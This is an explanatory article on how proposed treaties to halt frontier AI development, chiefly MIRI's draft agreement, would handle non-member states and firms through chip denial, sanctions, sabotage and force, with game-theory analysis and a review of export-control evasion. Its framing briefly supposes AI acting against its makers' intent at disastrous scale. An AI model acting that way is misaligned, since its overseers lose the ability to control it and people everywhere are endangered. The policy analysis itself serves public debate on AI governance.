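# How plans to halt AI would deal with countries and others that refuse to join

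## Why does a single holdout matter to a plan to halt AI?

A halt plan is a published proposal to stop developing the most capable artificial intelligence in many countries at once, or to hold its development below a set limit. The usual aim is to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built ASI. The companies that hope to build it work on frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time, and most of that work happens in the United States and China.

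Any plan to halt AI has to deal with holdouts, which are states, companies or groups that do not accept the halt, whether they never joined, quit, or only pretend to comply. Most treaties survive a few holdouts, but the people who write halt plans tend to think theirs might not.

### What a halt restricts

Developers train a frontier model by running huge quantities of data through specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers a little at a time. They call the computing power this takes "compute", and they measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. About 30 models had passed that mark by 2025, according to the *Summary* of a halt plan by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about ASI for many years.

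*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan as a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

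Members would also keep track of chips. Since chips differ in speed, the draft counts them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (roughly $500,000 of equipment in 2025, about what a well-funded university lab owns) would have to house it in a monitored facility. This limit backs up the training limit, because 16 H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so someone using them in secret would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

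The most contentious part of Scher and colleagues' plan is a ban on research into more efficient training methods and faster AI chips. The ban would not cover narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. They propose it because better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take around 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level where monitoring begins.

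### The weakest link

MIRI wants these limits everywhere because it expects ASI built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). On that view, people in a country that stopped its own work years ago would die along with those in the country that carried on. In a post on states that stay outside its agreement, MIRI writes that it "only takes one uncautious non-party AI project" to cancel out the sacrifices of every member.

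India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs, and North Korea left it and did the same. Most people still consider the treaty a success, because a new nuclear power does not in itself destroy the world. Scher and colleagues consider a single ASI about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so their agreement would require more of its members. Besides promising not to help others get the technology, as nuclear states do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders.

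A holdout can be dangerous even if it means well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point to the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten developers each make an honest estimate of whether a new system is safe to build. Their estimates will differ, and the developer who goes ahead will be the one with the most optimistic estimate, which is quite likely to be wrong. Adding developers makes such a mistake more likely. So does a partial halt, because the developers who agree to stop are the cautious ones.

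Few people are as sure of disaster as MIRI, but many more accept a weaker form of the premise. The campaigner Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants a prohibition now, before another warning shot. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has at different times put the risk of extinction at 10% and at over 50%. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% risk ample reason to act. The weakest-link argument also works at that level, provided the harm crosses borders.

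### If the danger is smaller

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that a single holdout matters. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call catastrophic misalignment (AI acting against its makers' intent on a disastrous scale) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that more research could show whether it is. They also expect the harm from accidents to fall mainly on the country that was careless. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never set off an arms race the way nuclear weapons did. Their argument covers only accidents and leaves out military AI.

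The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) describes attempts to stop AI from spreading as brittle, because they depend on a single chokepoint and one breakthrough in cheap training could undo them. It favors resilience instead, such as patching software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. MIRI has the same worry about cheap training, which is why it wants to restrict research. Both camps expect a halt to leak, but they disagree about whether one leak is fatal.

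How much a single holdout matters depends largely on whether AI will soon automate its own improvement. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that a self-improvement loop will start within 2 to 10 years and remove most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now take that possibility seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change, and that highly capable models will stay widely available whatever governments do.

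Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to examine how big the danger would have to be for a state to prefer a halt. In their model, two states each decide to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1. Racing brings a 15% risk of losing control of the AI, in which case each state loses an amount C, no matter who caused it.

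In a case simpler than any they plot, two states are evenly matched, the winner gains everything and the loser nothing, and a state that races while the other pauses always wins. If winning is worth 1 and both states pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If racing carries a 15% risk of losing control, and C is how bad that would be relative to how good winning would be, a state that races while the other pauses can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing is therefore the better choice unless C is above about 2.3. If the risk is only 1%, C has to be above 49.

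Suppose the rival is a holdout and races regardless. A state that pauses still faces the 15% risk from the rival's race and also gives up its own chance of the prize. In this simple case, the state does better to race, however terrible it thinks the catastrophe would be. Mutual restraint can last while each side trusts the other to keep to it, but one determined holdout is enough to end it.

A reader who puts the danger at 1% can still want a halt, but must think, as many people do, that extinction is about fifty times as bad as supremacy is good. A reader who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that accidents stay local will see hardly any shared danger. To that reader, the holdout mostly endangers itself or is an ordinary military and commercial rival, and the harsher measures against it seem to have large downsides and little benefit. Some will support a halt for other reasons, such as mass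 unemployment or the misuse of AI by terrorists. Those reasons can justify pressure on outsiders, but it is much harder to conclude from them that a single holdout would defeat the plan.

### Five kinds of holdout

Who the holdout is matters at least as much as what it is doing. Five kinds call for different treatment:

- A weak state has few chips and depends on trade with countries inside the agreement. It is unlikely to reach the frontier alone, and matters mostly as a place where other people could work.
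- A nuclear-armed state such as Russia, India or North Korea may be no further along in AI, but nobody can attack its data centres without thinking about a nuclear reply.
- The United States or China could build ASI soonest. Scher and colleagues give each of them a seat and a veto on the council that runs their agreement, so the absence of either would change what the agreement is.
- A member that cheats or quits already has chips and trained staff. Other governments can see a state quit, whereas a cheat may go unnoticed for years.
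- A company or group has no army, and it usually sits inside some state's jurisdiction, but it can move. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries working towards AI at the human level, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most would lack the compute to get there today.

A real holdout can be several of these at once. North Korea is poor, has nuclear weapons, and has already withdrawn from a similar treaty.

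### Harm without building ASI

A holdout can damage a halt without coming close to building ASI. MIRI lists many ways this can happen, and one is by costing members money. Members have to monitor every country outside the halt, including those that turn out to be harmless. The cost is highest at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. It is hardest on small countries with limited intelligence services, which gives them a reason to delay joining.

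Outside countries can also become havens. A member that wanted to cheat could move its forbidden research to a country that nobody inspects, and members who suspected this would begin to lose trust in each other. Individual researchers can leave too. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a few departures could significantly help a small programme. This may be the hardest indirect harm to contain, because knowledge is much easier to take across a border than chips are. Researchers abroad could also find more efficient algorithms, and each improvement would shrink the computing cluster that a secret project needs. But MIRI thinks a country short of compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way.

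Firms in a country outside the halt also have a commercial advantage. They pay nothing for compliance and can sell a more capable product, which lets them undercut firms inside. The firms that lose business will press their governments to leave the halt, or not to join. Firms outside will also lobby against joining, since they would profit from getting close to ASI and would not have to pay for a catastrophe. MIRI gives no figures for these effects, and some may be small, but they all tend to make the coalition smaller.

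Fear could do more damage than any of this. If members believe an outsider is rushing to build ASI and aren't certain they can stop it, those that have their own chips may abandon the agreement and join the race. This could happen even if the outsider only looks close to succeeding.

### What makes a response dangerous

Members therefore have reasons to act against a holdout early, but any action risks escalation, in which one step in a dispute provokes a stronger step in reply, up to war. The risk depends mainly on how visible the action is, whether it is reversible, what the target can do in return, and how little time each side has to decide.

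The target of an open measure knows who acted and what would make it stop. MIRI's draft uses this by requiring a member that resorts to force to give its reasons publicly and end the action once the forbidden work ends. But a government finds it hard to ignore a measure taken openly against it, since its own public is watching. Hidden measures avoid that problem, but Rendall and colleagues note that after a secret cyberattack, a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems are already compromised, and both sides may then go to war expecting to win.

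Governments will make mistakes, so it matters whether they can undo a measure. AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and outsiders will often have to guess what a data centre is doing. An official who wrongly refuses an export licence can grant it the next month, but nobody can undo an air strike or the deaths of the engineers in the building. A reversible measure also leaves the two sides something to bargain over.

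How a target could respond depends more on which country it is than on the measure used against it. A weak state can do little to a coalition of great powers, while the United States and China could each respond with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either one going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless computing. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

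Time may be the worst of the four for AI in particular. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan leaves many chips intact, which could make a breakout (a dash for a forbidden capability before others can stop it) quick. Scrapping the chips and the factories might stretch a breakout to a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they use now. If a breakout would be quick, a government that sees signs of a secret training run has to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The government it suspects knows this and has to guess what it will do. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

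## Which measures do the plans prescribe, and in what order?

The fullest rules for dealing with holdouts are in the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 and again in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026. Most of these rules are in Article XII, which covers both members and outsiders. Some other plans also start with economic pressure and keep force as a last resort, but they specify less and leave open who would decide.

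### The order in the MIRI agreement

Some measures would apply to every outsider from the start. Members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them, and MIRI also recommends banning imports of their AI services. Countries with many advanced chips could face sanctions and visa bans merely for staying out, if the rewards for joining failed to persuade them.

Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, a member may use force only if there is credible evidence that someone is working towards artificial superintelligence, and even then it should normally try other measures first: trade restrictions or economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The next step is Protective Actions, their term for sabotaging AI development with cyber operations, seizing chips, disabling particular facilities and using military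 force to destroy AI hardware.

This order is fairly loose. The peaceful measures are only examples, so a member doesn't have to try all of them or wait any set time for them to work. Article XII also doesn't rank sabotage, seizure and bombing. That ranking comes from MIRI's post on outsiders, which describes escalating from sanctions to cyber interdiction to seizing or disabling hardware. Under the agreement, a government would have to try malware before bombing only because Protective Actions must be "necessary and proportionate".

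A member may also skip the peaceful steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which Article XII does not define. An ASI project could easily count as either. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would reach the agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day, if the work divided perfectly. But the ceiling is deliberately low, and Scher and colleagues do not expect a model trained with that much compute to be dangerous with current methods. A training run a thousand times larger would keep 100,000 H100s busy for about four months. That leaves time for a warning and some negotiation, but probably not for sanctions to change a government's mind. How many of the peaceful steps members used would depend mostly on how early they noticed the project.

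Scher and colleagues cite Iran as a precedent, and other states did escalate there from sanctions to sabotage to bombing. The Security Council imposed sanctions several times, the United States and Israel reportedly destroyed many centrifuges with the Stuxnet cyberweapon in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But fifteen years passed between the sabotage and the bombing. A coalition that found a large training run already under way would have much less time to see whether each step had worked.

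### What counts as working towards ASI

It is hard to prove what a developer is aiming at. Under Article II of Scher and colleagues' agreement, members therefore assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation from the agreement's technical body is trying to create ASI.

The definition sets a low bar. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A start-up in a non-member country that trained another would meet the definition, and wanting only to build a better chatbot would not be a defence. A member would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate, and it is hard to see how bombing a lone start-up could be.

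The head of the technical body may also change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change can stand for thirty days without the council's approval. Better algorithms may make such changes necessary. An outsider would have no say in them, and a training run it had already started could become a violation before it finished.

Under Article XI, a member that suspects another of a violation first asks it for an explanation. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. Scher and colleagues modelled this process on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an answer. If the answer doesn't satisfy the accuser, it can ask the council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the accused then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more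 monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

Countries that haven't joined have no equivalent procedure for clearing their names. The council may request information from them, but Article XI covers only disputes between members. Yet outsiders seem to need such a procedure more than members do. Members have inspectors in each other's data centres and can check a suspicion fairly easily, but they are much more likely to misread a country where nobody inspects anything. A later draft could easily fix this by offering outsiders the same five days and an inspection on request.

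### Who decides

Any single member can decide to use force without the council's permission and without showing anyone its evidence beforehand. When it acts, or as soon as security allows, it must publicly state its targets and its conditions for stopping, but the statement need not include its evidence. The council reviews the action afterwards, and if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can impose the same penalties on that member as on one that cheats.

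MIRI says in its summary of the agreement that members don't have to enforce the ban on outsiders, as long as they don't impede those who do. Enforcement would therefore be voluntary, and it would fall mostly to the United States, China and a handful of others, because few states could sabotage or destroy a defended data centre on another continent.

A good argument for letting one member act alone is that, if a single ASI could kill everyone, a coalition that had to vote first might act too late. Scher and colleagues hope that deadlines of hours and days will persuade members to wait for the council's ruling, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

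The drawback of letting any government strike on its own is a version of the unilateralist's curse. If thirty governments see the same ambiguous satellite pictures and any of them may strike, the one that does will tend to be the most alarmed. This is less of a problem because only a limited number of states have the means to strike.

Members also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation and not to retaliate. This might keep a strike from splitting the coalition, but it doesn't restrain a target outside the agreement, which has made no such promise.

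### When the accused sits on the council

The council begins with two members, the United States and China. It makes all "proactive" decisions by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. No rule requires a member to recuse itself when it is accused.

Suppose American intelligence finds signs of a secret training run in China. The United States asks for an explanation and, five days later, gets one it doesn't believe. It then asks for a challenge inspection, but that needs China's consent in the council, as do a finding that China broke the agreement and a call for sanctions. China could also veto any resolution in the UN Security Council. Because China can block every collective response in the agreement, the United States can only act alone, by imposing its own sanctions or taking Protective Action under Article XII.

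If the United States used force, the council would review the strike, but the United States could block any finding against itself. The other power could do the same if it carried out a strike. Either power could also block a finding against a close partner. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may grow, and under the consensus rule each new member would gain a veto.

This reading is somewhat uncertain because the article does not define "proactive". A finding of guilt may not count as a proactive decision, in which case the agreement has no rule for how two members who disagree would reach that finding.

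The agreement does give the two powers a much better view of each other. Each runs its own verification effort, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both. Inspectors from both countries have to approve, in writing and on site, any training run large enough to need monitoring. This would make it hard to cheat at a declared facility. Against a secret one, each side would depend on whistleblowers, its own spies and the other side's fear of being caught. That might well be enough, but it would rely on two rivals deterring each other, with no court that has authority over them.

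### What changed from the book draft

An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council that was closer to a court. The draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries elected by region. The council decides almost everything by majority vote, so if all fifteen attended, eight votes could send inspectors into China or condemn an American strike, even if the country concerned objected. The council would also report on every Protective Action to a conference of all the treaty's members, where each has one vote.

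The November agreement has neither the elected seats nor the conference. Scher and colleagues say the two-member council reflects who holds power in AI, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to approve changes. They also expect powerful states to join only if membership serves their security and economic interests. It is hard to imagine either government letting a majority of fifteen decide whether it may bomb a data centre, or whether someone else may bomb one of its own. The change therefore probably makes the agreement easier to sign, but it leaves no body that could rule against the two countries most able to break it.

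Article XII hardly changed between the two versions, which have the same standard of evidence, the same measures in the same order, and the same right for a single member to act. An earlier talk from August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), already discussed the same range of enforcement measures, from sanctions to destroying infrastructure.

### Holdouts in the other plans

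PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty that bans training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can guarantee the systems are safe. Its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) would create an agency to approve training runs, and it lists many ways to detect forbidden ones, such as tracking chips and monitoring energy use. It includes no penalties for countries that refuse to join. It calls for every member of the United Nations to sign, but doesn't say what would happen if a few did not.

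PauseAI sets out the penalties on a companion page, *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* It writes that a treaty needs strong enforcement, that economic sanctions may be sufficient, and that military intervention "might be necessary in extreme cases". The page does not define an extreme case or specify who would identify one. This is essentially MIRI's sequence of measures without the intermediate steps or the safeguards.

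A related plan is meant to reduce the need for punishment. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who include Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, propose a global "Compute Pause Button", which would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to compute through technical controls, tracing and regulation. Such a system might stop a holdout that relied on chips it controlled. A country with its own supply of chips would be harder to stop.

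Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. In its opening phase, countries would pass laws and set up institutions to prevent ASI for twenty years. International institutions would follow, to keep the halt from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry or rogue development by states or others. The plan's summary lists no penalties. The plan calls for a coordinated international response and warns of the dangers of a unilateral one. *Local detours on A Narrow Path*, a critique of the opening phase, finds its logic clear-headed but faults it for mostly leaving out political enforcement and incentives.

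The Existential Risk Observatory's plan, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), is a conditional treaty. Development above a compute threshold could continue under oversight, including audits of models and information security, until AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable and called a pause. *New AI safety treaty paper out* lists incentives among the five processes it examines, along with verification and auditing. A conditional treaty should be easier to join, since members give up little at first. But a government might sign while a pause was hypothetical and then refuse to pause when the institutes called for it, by which time it might be much closer to ASI.

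Scher and colleagues class Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, like their own plan, as a proposal to prevent superintelligence until the world is ready for it. Its subtitle calls for closing the gates to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at about the human level, as well as to superintelligence. Preventing AGI too would increase the number of potential holdouts, because it would also affect governments and companies that want AI workers but have no interest in building anything beyond human control.

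Other plans would rely less on the two leading powers for enforcement. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It would give every participating country, as well as an international body that controls compute, the means to monitor and halt dangerous AI development anywhere. MIRI's agreement also gives every member the right to act, but few have the ability. Spreading that ability to all members would make it harder for a great power to protect itself with a veto, but more governments could then act on a mistake. Eva B outlines an agreement for middle powers with economic penalties that rise from export controls to full isolation.

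All these schemes depend on finding the holdout's project. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 paper introduced in *Is a pause enforceable?*, compares the policies in eight proposals and looks for each measure's "breakdown point", the size below which a training run is too small for governments to catch. Below that point, a plan's choice of penalties makes little difference.

| Plan | Measures | Trigger | Who decides |
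|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement, November 2025 (Scher and colleagues) | Chip denial from the start; sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, UN appeal; then sabotage, seizure or military force | For force, credible evidence of work towards ASI, which includes unauthorised runs above the limits | Any one member acts; the United States and China review by consensus |
| Book draft, 2025 (If Anyone Builds It) | Nearly the same | The same standard | Any one member acts; a council of fifteen reviews by majority and reports to all members |
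| PauseAI | Sanctions; military intervention in extreme cases | Failure to comply with the treaty | Nobody named |
| *A Narrow Path* | International institutions to keep the halt stable; no penalties in the summary | Rivalry or rogue development | Not set out in the summary |
| Conditional treaty (*International Agreements on AI Safety*) | Audits, then a pause | Risk that AI safety institutes judge unacceptable | AI safety institutes |
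| *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* | Means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide | Thresholds announced in advance | An international body and every participating country |

### Does a halt need coercion?

PauseAI calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the others do. If so, countries will break an agreement that has no penalties. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue instead that rational states would want to comply, and that an ASI treaty probably would not need much enforcement.

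The case against racing starts from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race: that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. On those assumptions, racing looks like a terrible choice. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack before the project was finished. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge might be too powerful for a democracy to restrain. A government that understood these risks would prefer that nobody, including itself, built ASI.

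What it would still fear is being the only one to hold back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma: each side wants to cooperate if the other does, and to race if the other races. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with numbers. If both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table can also be read with the 2 and the 0 swapped, but then holding back would always be best and there would be no dilemma.)

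Let p be the chance that a state's rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. On these numbers, holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, so a state needs to be only about 11% sure that its rival will hold back too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification would not have to be close to perfect. They also expect it to work fairly well, because an ASI project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and because no country's economy yet depends on ASI. But they add that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites could make control harder.

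In another, much less encouraging example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build ASI if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It will therefore build ASI unless it becomes more than 90% sure that China won't. The two examples use different assumptions, and the second leaves out the danger of war, which Katzke and Futerman consider large. Still, a halt could require anywhere from slight to nearly complete trust, depending on how dangerous each government thinks its own project is.

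The argument also depends on how much a government thinks it would gain by racing alone. If it puts that gain at 12 instead of 2, above the 10 for mutual restraint, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. More trust no longer helps, because racing becomes more attractive to this government as it grows surer that everyone else has stopped.

MIRI's case for coercion rests on governments like this one. In their commentary on Article XII, Scher and colleagues write that military action must be available to deter even actors who "wrongly perceive" recklessly built ASI as beneficial. The threat need not be certain to work. If racing alone is worth 12 and being stopped is worth nothing, a chance of more than one in six of being stopped makes restraint the better choice, provided everyone else is holding back. A milder penalty could have the same effect if the government cared enough about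 it. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake, and visa bans seem unlikely to do so either.

Katzke and Futerman were answering some of the people who see ASI as a prize. They cite a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Katzke and Futerman might reply that their argument is about what happens once leaders understand the danger, but leaders will not all understand it at once. If the United States and China had already joined, the countries still outside would probably include those least convinced of the danger. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore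 more useful for explaining why the two leading powers might keep an agreement than for deciding what to do about a holdout.

Both sides expect a country that races to build ASI to face attack, but they disagree about whether a treaty should say so. Katzke and Futerman reject the idea that a treaty must provide for airstrikes. They also think that a country building ASI would probably end up in conflict with its rivals, and that the prospect of this "may be enforcement enough".

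Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats unspoken. They argue for writing theirs down because a clear threat deters better and a written rule can limit abuse, for instance by forbidding annexation and regime change. The first reason is plausible, particularly for a government that doesn't realise how seriously others take the danger. But the precedents they cite, such as Iran and Iraq, show states using force, not that an explicit threat would have worked better than a tacit one. The limits on abuse could restrain most members, but would restrain the United States and China least, since either could block the council from finding that it had broken those limits.

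## Can denying chips stop a country that stays outside?

Export denial means refusing to sell chips or chip-making machines to a country that stays outside. It would probably keep most such countries from training a frontier model, since only a handful of companies can make the chips. China would be harder to stop because it has its own chip industry, and US restrictions on its access to AI chips since 2022 have had mixed results.

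### Where suppliers could refuse

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. TSMC makes most of the AI processors in two or three plants. It prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data quickly. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

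Each of these companies could refuse to supply a holdout. If Nvidia stops selling, the holdout gets no more of its chips but can try to design its own. If TSMC won't manufacture those designs, the holdout needs its own factory. ASML can keep it from equipping one, and can slow an existing factory by withholding spare parts and engineers. Even if the holdout got past all this, without a supply of fast memory its processors would spend much of their time waiting for data.

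A holdout needs every step of chipmaking, so suppliers can stop it by refusing at any one step, provided that every supplier at that step takes part. MIRI concludes that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, no outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. That seems right for at least a decade, but it assumes that China joins.

Article VI of the agreement by Scher and colleagues would make these refusals a rule. Sales of AI chips and chip-making machines to outsiders would carry a "presumption of denial", so a seller would need special authorisation, which either the United States or China could veto. The article is stricter about machines than about chips, even between members, because a chip lasts a few years but a factory can keep producing chips for many. Members would also track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre,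 and halt production at any plant where they couldn't do this.

Article VI would cover far more than AI chips. Outsiders would need authorisation to buy any chip made with a 28-nanometre or newer process, which includes the processors in most phones and laptops. (The number labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers are newer.) If members used this power fully, it would amount to a broad trade penalty.

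Outsiders could still remotely rent chips in members' data centres. Inspectors would monitor those chips, so a renter could run existing AI models but not do a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues say that members could ban outsiders from renting chips, or even from using members' AI models. But there is a good case for allowing rentals, because a country that can rent has less reason to build its own data centres, and the coalition can see what it is doing.

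A country that stays outside would still have the chips it already owns. MIRI expects this stock to shrink, since chips break down with use and become obsolete with age. Breakdown would limit the country, but obsolescence would limit it less under a halt. A chip becomes obsolete when rivals have better ones, and Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better chips. An old chip can also be used to train a dangerous model long after it has stopped being profitable.

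### The American controls

American chip export controls are the best test of export denial so far, although they have a different purpose. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as half of a strategy to widen the gap in compute and get the United States to AGI first. That strategy only has to keep a rival behind, whereas a halt has to keep a holdout below an absolute level of computing power, however much the coalition's members have.

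The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls in October 2022. Companies soon found ways round them. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the rules relied too heavily on the speed of the connections between chips, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale. The rules also made too little allowance for how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips. In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, although the controls were meant to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometres.

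American policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system called the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. According to the Hudson Institute, another think tank, the Trump administration blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December it also approved the more powerful H200.

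In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set terms for sales of advanced chips to China. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers, and buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users.

The United States has never tried to deny China chips completely for any length of time, so its record is not evidence that total denial would fail. The record does show how hard it is for a government to keep refusing a large customer. In a halt, China and the United States could each veto a sale, which would make it harder for either to loosen the rules alone. But American policy changed course within months, and a halt might have to last for decades.

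### Smuggled and rented chips

Many restricted chips reach China anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up there use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. A million H100s working together at full speed could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI ceiling, in about twelve days. In practice, the chips have many owners and would be hard to combine.

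Some of the evidence is in public trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as Taiwanese and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. Some of these are ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. They find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026.

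Until recently, Chinese companies could legally get much of the same computing power by renting chips abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia. By August 2026, a US agency was mapping these rentals after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

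Tan also mentions INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan considers that far too few to train a new frontier model, so a leak of this size hardly matters in a race between great powers. It could still seriously violate a halt, because the chips would be plenty to break the MIRI limit. Even if each were no faster than an H100, together they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days.

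### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to restrict the rental of AI compute abroad. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting round existing controls through data centres in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres already serving them have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers of these chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever their customers are, because BIS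 considers those countries likely routes for smuggling.

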